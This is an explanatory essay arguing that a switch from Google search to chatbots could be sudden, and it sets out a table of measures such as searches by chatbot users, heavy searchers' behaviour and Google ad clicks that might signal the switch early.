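People could keep using Google for a long time and then switch to chatbots quickly. Suppose a person asks ten kinds of question and opens whichever tool is better for most of them. As chatbots go from being better at two kinds to five, the person keeps opening Google. Once chatbots are better at six, the person starts opening the chatbot first, and all ten kinds may move within weeks. A phone maker could cause the same jump for hundreds of millions of people by replacing its search box with a chatbot in one software update. Google's queries could grow steadily until then, so their growth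 could not be used to predict the switch.

Other measures might. The table lists some that should change before or during such a switch.

| Measure | Sign of displacement | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by long-standing chatbot users | A decline that keeps deepening | About 39% lower after 20 to 30 weeks on US desktops, to July 2025 |
| Searches by households that search the most | A decline | None detected after February 2025 |
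| Google queries outside AI Mode | A fall while the total rises | Google publishes no count |
| Searches for brand names | A fall, as people buy through chatbots | No decline in 2022–2023 |
| Clicks on Google's ads | A sustained fall | Up 8% in the third quarter of 2026 |

Heavy searchers are especially important because they make so many of the searches. If half of households make 10 searches a week and the other half make 50, a 36% cut by the lighter searchers removes only 6% of all searches.

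Ad clicks will probably respond late to chatbot use, since ads tend to accompany the searches that chatbots replace least. But growth in ad clicks has already slowed. Rijo reports an 11% rise over the first nine months of 2026, which implies a rise of 12% or 13% in the first half, before the 8% of the third quarter. One weak quarter could have many causes, but if clicks began to fall while Google's query count kept rising, AI Mode follow-ups or automated queries would be a likely explanation for the added queries.
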